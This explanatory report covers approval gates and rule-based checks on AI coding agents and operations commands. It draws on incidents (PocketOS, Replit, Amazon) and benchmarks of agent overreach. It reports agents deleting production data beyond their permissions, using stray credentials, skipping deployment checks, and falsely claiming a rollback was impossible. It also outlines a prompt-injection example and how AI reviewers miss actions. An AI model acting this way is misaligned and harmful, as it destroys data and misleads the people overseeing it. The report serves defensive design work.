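# Human approval and rule-based checks for AI-generated code patches and operations commands

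## What stands between an AI's output and a production system

Companies put human approval and rule-based checks between AI models and their production systems. Production systems are the live servers, applications and databases that customers or staff depend on, as opposed to the copies that engineers keep for testing. Language models now advise the people who look after these systems, write changes to their source code, and run commands on them. A mistake in any of these outputs can delete records or take a service offline. A gate is a point where an output waits until an approver, which can be a written rule, another model or a person, lets it through.

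### Advice, patches and commands

When an AI gives advice, a person has to act on it before it can affect a production system. For example, an engineer might ask why a report runs slowly, and the model might suggest removing an index from the database. The database changes only if the engineer runs the command, using access rights granted by the company. If the engineer pastes the command in without reading it, this step delays the change by only a few seconds.

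A patch is a proposed change to source code or configuration. Its author normally submits it as a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the change before someone merges it into the shared code. Release software then builds a new version of the program and installs it in production. A bad patch does no harm to customers before that release, and may do none for weeks afterwards if the fault is in a rarely used part of the program.

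Commands take effect as soon as they run, so they can change a system faster than code patches can. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, proposing actions and receiving their results until the task is done. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small software company's production database and backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PC Gamer reported that the incident ended well, thanks to the company's hosting provider.

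One product can produce all of these, depending on its settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for its coding agent Codex, describes a read-only mode for chatting or planning. In the default mode for a folder with version control (software that keeps every earlier version of a file), Codex edits files and runs commands in that folder without asking. Two separate settings control this behavior. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically reach, such as which folders it can write to and whether it has network access. The approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

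### One request, followed to the live system

Suppose an engineer types "clean up the old database copies" into an agent that has access to the company's cloud account. The sentence goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex harness combines the engineer's sentence with standing instructions, a list of the available tools, and a note on the current folder and permissions, then sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action. A call to Codex's shell tool contains the command to run and can also give the folder to run it in and a time limit.

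The first call here would probably just list the databases, which is harmless. The harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Suppose the list contains "shop_copy_2023", "shop_copy_test" and "shop_replica". The engineer's sentence doesn't make clear whether the replica is a leftover or the standby that serves half the customers. The model then produces a call that deletes all three. The harness forwards it to the cloud provider with the company's credentials, and the provider's software checks that the credentials are valid and deletes the databases. The harness reports success to the model, which writes a final message saying that the old copies have been cleaned up.

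Similar incidents have happened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case from the company's internal incident log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Fortune (2026) reported on an agent that erased a live website and its database instead of cleaning up duplicates.

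Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, and other software, called the harness, acts on it. A company can therefore put a check in the harness that works whatever text the model produces. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never touch production data", is much weaker. According to Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, its coding agent, instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program around it allows.

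The harness doesn't cover everything, however. Some tools, including web search and a code-running service, run on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, they have usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the response, so a gate in the customer's harness comes too late. Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, and Bolin warns that tools from outside add-on servers have to enforce their own limits. The loop also puts every tool result back into the prompt, so hidden instructions in a web page or file can redirect the agent from its user's task. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

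### Where a gate can sit

For the database request, the last chance to prevent the deletion comes after the model has produced the call and before the harness runs it. *Agent tool governance*, a manual page for GitLab's software development platform, describes a check at this point, "before a tool is invoked".

If the engineer had asked for a script that removes old copies every night, the output would have been a patch, and the company could have stopped it at two further points. The first is the merge, where a reviewer reads the pull request and approves it or sends it back. The second is the release. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, a company can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers for a deployment. The job waits until one of them approves, and the others don't need to review it.

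Rollback restores the state that existed before an action. It doesn't stop the action, so it is only loosely a gate, but it affects how strict the other gates need to be. Anthropic lets Claude Code's auto mode edit files inside a project folder without review of each edit, partly because people can inspect those edits later through version control. OpenAI recommends that Codex start in read-only mode in folders without version control. A deleted database has no such history unless somebody kept a backup out of the agent's reach. In the nine-second case, the same call deleted the data and the backups.

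### Allow, ask and deny

A gate in front of a tool call can return "allow", "ask" or "deny". If it returns "allow", the harness runs the call without notifying anyone. If it returns "ask", the call waits for an approver. If it returns "deny", the harness refuses the call. A rule engine is software that compares a proposed action with written rules and returns one of these results.

GitLab sorts tools into those that read, those that write and those that delete. By default, it allows reading and requires approval for the rest. The agent in the example could therefore list the databases freely, but the deletion would bring up a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. The engineer would at least have a chance to notice the replica. If the engineer rejects the deletion, the agent receives a signal that the user refused and may try another way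 to achieve the same goal.

GitLab removes a denied tool from the list of tools available to the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can do the same, or it can leave the tool available and block only particular calls. Designers also have to decide what happens when the check itself fails. GitLab's system fails closed, meaning that the agent gets no tools if the rule service keeps failing.

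In Codex, the user answers approval requests by default, but one setting sends eligible requests to an AI reviewer, a separate model call that decides whether the action may run. Practice on who answers these requests changed quickly during 2026. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April and found that all of them involved people in some way. Fifteen asked for approval at run time, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 used written policies. They took this as a sign that companies did not trust a model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

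Four months later, Anthropic made an AI reviewer the default approver for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, according to its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that customers review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

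### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

A gate's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Its false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it stops. If a person responds to an "ask" by approving the deletion of a live replica, that also counts as a miss, because the person is part of the gate.

Anthropic published both rates for an early version of Claude Code's AI reviewer. Its engineers tested the reviewer on 52 overeager actions from employees' real sessions, the kind that a user would not have approved, and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The reviewer missed 17% of the overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls. In approximate counts, treating all the ordinary calls as harmless:

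| | Let through | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 (misses) | 43 | 52 |
| Harmless actions | 9,960 | 40 (false blocks) | 10,000 |

The two rates, 9 out of 52 and 40 out of 10,000, come from rows that Anthropic collected separately, so the table doesn't show how common harmful actions are in daily work. That frequency matters a lot to whoever has to deal with the stops. If one action in a thousand is harmful, 10,000 actions include 10 harmful ones. This gate would stop about 8 of those, along with about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Roughly five stops in six would be false alarms, even though the gate blocks less than half a percent of harmless actions.

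The 17% is a loose figure, too. With only 52 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

Lowering the share of harmful actions a gate misses tends to raise the share of ordinary calls it blocks, and vice versa. Anthropic's reviewer has a fast filter, followed by a slower check that looks only at what the filter flagged. The filter on its own missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the slower check cut the share of ordinary calls blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. A gate that denies everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless, so a buyer can learn very little from a vendor who quotes only one rate.

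### Approval before AI, and what AI alters

Formal approval of system changes predates language models. NIST's *CM-3*, an entry in the US standards institute's catalog of security controls, requires organizations to review each proposed change to a controlled system, approve or disapprove it with its security effects in mind, and keep a record. A stricter control in the same family, reproduced on the reference site STIG Viewer, requires two qualified people to carry out a change together. Many such requirements are based on separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a change may not also approve it.

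Companies have traditionally met these requirements by having a senior manager or a change advisory board, a group outside the team, approve changes. DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, found in its 2019 study that this kind of approval slowed delivery, and it found no evidence that more formal processes were associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval leads teams to release work in larger batches, which carry more risk. DORA recommends peer review during development, supported by automated tests. The research predates AI agents and reports associations across organizations, but it gives reason to doubt that requiring more approvals will make agents safer.

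According to Bolin, a single instruction to an AI can set off hundreds of tool calls, and no board can meet to review each one. For patches, the difficulty is the number of pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had ordered staff to double output with AI. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

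The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and incidents, and they studied only one enthusiastic company with unlimited AI budgets. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the imbalance extends beyond that company and describes a split over what to do about it. At the extremes, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", while some developers want a person accountable at every step.

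AI authors differ from human ones most in accountability. A colleague has to answer for a careless patch, but a model has no job or reputation to lose. Every patch to the kernel, the core of the open-source Linux operating system, needs a sign-off line in which the submitter certifies the right to contribute the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding that line and requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. This rule makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't provide a second reviewer. When the engineer who prompted the agent also approves its patch, the record shows an author and an approver, but only one person has looked at the change.

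## How AI advice, patches and commands have caused damage

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agents misbehaved. Besides the deleted branches, the log includes a case where an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another where an agent tried to run migrations (scripts that change a database's structure) against a production database. Anthropic attributes all of these cases to agents taking more initiative than the user intended.

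### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic calls this kind of overreach "overeagerness" and lists it as one of four causes of dangerous actions. An overeager agent works toward the right goal but goes further than the user would approve. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, searched configuration files for other access tokens. After a deployment failed a preliminary check, another agent reran the command with a flag that skips the check. Both actions look like ordinary problem-solving, so they are hard to catch.

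In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges the blast radius, which is how many systems, users or records an action can damage if it is wrong. For example, it takes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. Anthropic's log includes a similar case, in which a user typed "cancel my job" and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to somebody else.

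In prompt injection, an attacker might add a line to a file instructing the agent to post the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent might do it. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action. The cause matters more when a company chooses other remedies. Naming the job in the request would have kept the agent away from the wrong one, but careful wording doesn't help much against a file that an attacker has tampered with. The public incidents at Amazon, PocketOS and Replit involved no known attacker.

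### Advice and code changes at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week in early March 2026. Amazon said publicly that only one of them involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and says its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. This account understates the AI tool's role, since the user error was following the tool's bad advice.

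The engineer was the check on the AI's advice here and did not stop it. A warning about the age of the wiki page might have helped, as might a limit on how much of the store one mistake could affect. Amazon more or less concedes that its limits were too weak.

NDTV, relaying internal documents that Business Insider obtained, distinguishes this case from the largest outage of the week, though some coverage merged the two. On March 2, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of the triggers. On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval process. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, the advice case was probably the one on March 2, and the March 5 outage, which lost about fifty times as many orders, did not involve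 AI.

Of the incidents in this episode, the March 5 outage comes closest to damage from a patch, though Amazon says that none of them involved AI-written code. Harm from AI-written patches is harder to trace than harm from commands, because patches that pass their tests can still be unfit to merge, and their faults may surface long after release.

Accounts of Amazon's response conflict. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* pointed out that Amazon had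 always had code review, but that separate approval for AI output was new.

Amazon denies this. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In a public statement, it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false" and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions. However, Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times reported that it saw two versions of the meeting document and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

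According to NDTV, Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, during which two people must review each change. This rule seems to apply whether or not an engineer used AI, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial. The Financial Times account of senior sign-off contradicts that denial, and outsiders can't determine which version engineers received. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorization requirements among the problems Treadwell identified, and adding another required sign-off won't fix that problem unless software enforces it.

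In mid-December, according to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's Kiro coding tool make certain changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon called it an "extremely limited event" that affected a single service in parts of mainland China.

### The PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS, which sells reservation systems to car rental firms, lost its database in nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

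The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's identification number. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data.

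The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Accounts differ on whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane says that PocketOS created the token only to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it worked for every operation Railway offers. Crane also says that Railway had no narrower kind. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that Railway did have tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project. PocketOS had the widest kind, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.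 The AI Incident Database describes the token only as a "broadly scoped API token".

Both sides agree that a token made for a minor chore could delete production data. A token limited to the staging environment would presumably have prevented this. Workspace, project and environment limits restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do.

Two of Anthropic's causes seem to have combined here. The agent used a credential it happened to find, which is Anthropic's own example of overeagerness. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, that was an honest mistake about blast radius. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but this one fits the sequence of events.

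The instructions for PocketOS's agent prohibited destructive git commands (git is the usual version-control program) unless the user asked for them, and Crane says the project's own safety rules were also in place. These rules were sentences in a prompt, and nothing between the agent and Railway enforced them. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If it had asked, the request would have shown a long identification number but not that the volume was live, so an approver would have had to look that up.

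Railway had no gate at this point either. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions made through its API took effect at once. The company knew about the difference. An employee explained that the recovery window covered only the website in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread about a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days earlier. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway also recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

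### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI tools for building software, deleted the production database of the software investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had told it not to touch anything because of a code freeze, when nobody may change the system. Vanlightly, who recounts the case on a personal blog, adds that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

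The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which still had the access it needed to delete the database. An enforced freeze would have withdrawn that access or made the harness refuse every write until the freeze ended. The false statement about rollback was a second failure, one of advice. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered.

### A job that nobody stopped

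A case that came to light in July 2026 caused a financial loss without any destructive command. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, reported that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job using Anthropic's Claude. The job ran 860% over budget, implying a budget of a little under $190,000, and then failed. The spending went unnoticed for nearly five months, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*.

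A gate that checks one action at a time is badly suited to preventing this kind of loss, since each request to the model may be cheap and harmless. Amazon needed a running total of costs, with a limit at which the job had to stop until someone renewed it.

### Vague instructions under test

Individual incidents can't show how often agents overreach, because nobody records how often they run without incident. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a test of what agents do when an instruction is harmless but incomplete. Its 69 families of tasks come from DevOps (developing software and keeping it running) and include deleting a stale branch, silencing an alert and rolling back a release in staging. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool.

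Each family of prompts has 32 wordings that vary in three ways. The intended action has four levels of clarity, from fully stated to barely hinted at. The target also has four levels, from a unique name to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects. The blast radius has two levels, since the wording places the task on either a contained system or a shared or production one. Across all families, there are 2,208 prompts. The files, tools and correct action stay the same within a family, so any difference in behavior comes from the wording.

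After each run, a hand-written script compares the system before and after. It checks whether the agent performed the intended action, whether it touched a wrong object, and whether it exceeded the necessary scope, for example with a broader deletion command than the task required. Touching a wrong object or exceeding the scope counts as a boundary violation. A run counts as safe only if the agent performed the intended action without a boundary violation.

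Ji and colleagues ran five pairings of agent and model. The first three columns of figures give shares of all runs, and the last gives the share of violations among runs in which the agent acted:

| Agent and model | Safe | Violated a boundary | Asked the user | Violations when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
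| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |

Agents violated a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, still a large share. The paper's abstract gives the range as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, which is correct only for runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe runs and also the most violations, because it acted 83% of the time and almost never asked. A test that scored only completed tasks would have made it look like the best of the five.

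Agents did the most damage when instructions were vague about which object to act on. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% were safe, and the share that touched a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often work out what to do from a unique name. Without one, it finds several candidates in the folder or on the server, picks a plausible one and proceeds. Even with a fully named target, 31.4% of runs went beyond the necessary scope.

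Cues about blast radius hardly changed the agents' behavior. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones, and the safe share was about 42% to 43% either way. They asked questions about equally often whatever the blast radius, but more often as the target got vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that a vague target gives the agent something specific to ask about, such as which of three branches the user means. A warning that the system is live signals danger but doesn't identify a missing fact.

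On average, a mention of production in the prompt did not by itself make these agents noticeably more cautious. However, blast radius had only two levels, so the test varied it less than the other two features. The averages also combine vague requests with ones in which the user clearly named the target and the action, where acting on a production system is correct.

How often agents exceeded the necessary scope depended heavily on the type of system. They did so in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and similar work, 16.0% on release pipelines, 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a trend because it comes from only a few task families. Their explanation is that a mistaken edit to one branch stays in that branch, while an edit to a routing or alerting rule affects everything that depends on the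 rule.

The harness also affected how often the model asked the user. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5% under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it, but they did not test that explanation.

All of these runs had per-action confirmation switched off. The violation rates therefore describe what agents would send to a rule-based check or a human reviewer, but not how much of it would be stopped. They also don't estimate accident rates in everyday use, because only one of the 32 wordings in each family is fully explicit and set on a contained system. The agents worked in isolated containers, with imitations of the heavier cloud tools, and lacked the background knowledge that a company's staff would use to work out which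 object someone meant.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small, older models, and Ji and colleagues call their results a snapshot. They built UnderSpecBench so that newer models can run on the same prompts. But stronger models can also cause damage. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database ran on what Crane calls Anthropic's flagship. That agent got access to the volume by using a stray credential, which UnderSpecBench does not score.

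## Deciding which outputs must be stopped for review

Most of an agent's tool calls list files, read logs or run tests. If a company stops all of them for review, its engineers waste attention on harmless calls. To decide which outputs to stop, the company has to estimate how likely each one is to do harm and how severe the harm would be.

### What makes an output risky

How much harm a mistake does depends mostly on the type of action, the environment, whether anyone can undo the action, and its blast radius. Its likelihood depends mostly on whether the agent has the right target and whether the user asked for this exact action.

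The type of action is easiest to determine when each tool does only one thing. GitLab, for example, sorts tools into read, write and delete. A single shell command can do all three, so Anthropic has its AI reviewer judge what the command would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer looks at the script. Reading can also be unsafe, because an agent that reads a password file and puts the password in a web request leaks it without changing anything in the company's systems.

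The environment can turn a trivial action into a serious one. When Anthropic had a model grade real sessions for harm from 0 to 10, overwriting a local scratch file counted as 0, deleting rows from a production database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one is a leak, so the AI reviewer now checks whether the destination is public. An agent's assigned environment is a poor guide to what its actions will affect. For example, PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it deleted a production volume.

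Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls reversibility the most important criterion for how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gives the example of an agent told to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, is reasonable. Permanently deleting it is riskier, even though the user's instruction is the same. The text of a command often doesn't show whether it can be undone. For example, a git command that discards uncommitted work is harmless if there is none, so Anthropic's reviewer gets the repository's status first. Backups help only if they survive the deletion, and PocketOS's were on the same volume as its live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

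Blast radius includes the target and everything that depends on it. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Killing one process is routine, but this action was dangerous because it targeted so many pods.

Agents go wrong much more often when the target is unclear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. When the request named the target, the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 0% to 3% of cases. When it gave only a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my", they did so in 31% to 75%. These agents ran on newer models than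 the ones Ji and colleagues tested, but vague targets still caused most of the out-of-scope proposals. A program can partly test whether the user specified the target by checking whether the name in a deletion command appears in the request.

An action can serve the user's goal without being something the user asked for. Anthropic's reviewer treats "can we fix this?" as a question, and anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Pochampally tested ten models on pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one feature. The models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the action was no longer requested. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, although some of those pairs also changed something else. In these tests, the models were judging an action shown to them. Every model stopped to ask the user less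 often when it had to carry out the task itself, so a company can't rely on an agent to stop where it would advise stopping.

Sometimes nobody has told the agent what it is allowed to do. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results, such as a rule that users may delete only their own files. The products' AI reviewers missed 67–92% of out-of-scope actions, but only 8–26% after one sentence about the permitted scope was added. When the agents repeated all the tasks with that sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. Adding such a sentence takes little effort, though a hurried user would probably write a worse one than the benchmark's, which came from its answer key.

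### Why a model's confidence doesn't count

A model's stated confidence is an estimate of whether its work will succeed, rather than of the likelihood of harm. An agent can state with certainty, and correctly, that a deletion command will work, yet have no permission to delete anything. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) suggests that low-confidence actions may need human authorization, but it does not evaluate the idea.

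Models' estimates of whether their own patches are correct are also poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 hard coding tasks. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance that each finished patch was correct. The average estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was 77%, but only 22% of its patches worked. The corresponding figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. A company could correct for consistent overestimates, but these estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. A working patch got a higher estimate than a failed one about 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

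Those models are about a year old, but *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar gap: halfway through long tasks, mean confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. Training can improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding small models for estimates that matched the outcome. The models learned to recognize earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. It may therefore be worth adding a check when a model reports low confidence, but high confidence is not a good reason to skip one.

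### When a check pays for itself

A gate pays for itself when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·F

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions the gate catches, and L is the loss if a harmful action goes through. The cost of one check is c, the false-block rate is f, and the cost of a false block is F. The left side is the average loss the gate prevents per action. The right side is the cost of checking that action plus the average cost of blocking harmless ones.

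Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and a human check takes three minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, which costs $5. If the check catches 13.6% of harmful actions and never blocks a harmless one, it saves money only if a harmful action would cost more than about $36,800 ($5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136)).

Suppose an AI check costs $0.02, catches 89% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, and each false block costs $10. The right side comes to about $0.06, and dividing it by 0.001 × 0.89 gives about $67. False blocks account for two-thirds of the $0.06. The $10 may be too high, since Anthropic says the agent usually needs only a single retry after a false block.

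The values of p, c and F are illustrative. Both values of d come from a study in which Anthropic tried the same dangerous commands on paid testers and on its AI reviewer. The value of f comes from the separate test of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, which Anthropic ran on an earlier version of the reviewer. Using these values together could make the AI check look better than it is, because a reviewer strict enough to catch 89% of dangerous commands might also block more harmless actions.

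Yang and colleagues measured both rates on the same tasks and found them much worse. Claude Code's reviewer caught 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. With those rates and everything else unchanged, the AI check is worth using only if a bad action would cost more than about $8,000. However, the tasks were deliberately vague, and nearly a third of the actions that reached the reviewer were out of scope. If p is that high, the threshold falls to about $17.

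The chance of harm therefore matters a great deal. Keeping the other figures from the two worked examples, the break-even losses are:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Human check pays above | AI check pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $370 | $0.63 |
| 1 in 100 | $3,700 | $7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $36,800 | $67 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $368,000 | $674 |

Human review makes sense for actions whose risk attributes already mark them as suspicious, but very little sense for a random sample of tool calls. The same arithmetic applies to adding a second check. If an AI reviewer removes 89% of the harmful actions, about one in 9,000 of the actions it lets through is harmful. Having a person check all the remaining actions would then be worth the cost only if a harmful action caused more than about $330,000 in damage, even if people caught the AI's misses as often as they catch other harmful actions.

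### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses average losses, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $20 million loss, a human check that catches 13.6% of harmful actions saves an average of $2.72, so by the formula a $5 check isn't worthwhile. But a company that couldn't survive a $20 million loss might sensibly pay for the check anyway. The formula also treats each action separately, so it can miss a runaway total across many actions, as in Amazon's $1.8 million job.

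Companies also rarely know p. It changes with the wording of the request, and people may not agree on which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, label 125 difficult agent actions. They agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real reviewers could agree more or less. A company can at least calculate the break-even loss for several values of p and see whether its decision changes.

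The formula also treats c and d as fixed, although both depend on how much else the reviewer has to read. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that a reviewer who rechecks a reliable part of a program has less time for a fragile one. That lost time should count against the check. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions and gets steadily worse after that. When the gate sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. These results follow from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it in people.

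Running automated checks before human review keeps reviewers from spending time on changes that fail them. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division on changes to agents themselves, recommends running automated tests first on every change. Minor wording changes need only these tests, new tool integrations also need a colleague's review, and increases in an agent's autonomy need approval from a technical lead and a business owner.

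### Scores and hard conditions

A company can combine the risk attributes into a score, where a good value on one makes up for a bad value on another. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system called GuardedAct that does this for repairs to failing online services. It simulates each proposed repair and estimates the blast radius, B, from how much traffic the affected services carry and how long they would be degraded. It then calculates

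score = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed in the same incident, and r measures how easily someone can undo that type of repair. The value of r is 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration and 0.10 for restarting a service. A repair runs automatically if it scores at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person.

A restart is the hardest of GuardedAct's actions to undo, but it still runs automatically if its blast radius is less than about 44% of the largest one (Bmax). A configuration rollback can't score below 0.90, so it always runs automatically, however many services it would disrupt. Because Bmax comes from the current incident, a damaging repair can pass when the alternatives are worse. The score doesn't include certainty about the target, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a repair aimed at the wrong service can still run automatically.

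In tests on five kinds of fault in one application, repairs made with the system degraded 5.2% of previously unaffected services, compared with 25.6% when the model's repairs ran unchecked. People had to review 35% of actions.

Hard conditions don't allow this kind of trade. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, set out a way to judge AI advice in industrial plants, with profiles for a chemical reactor and a distillation column. A proposed action must pass five gates:

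- The record of the action is complete and valid.
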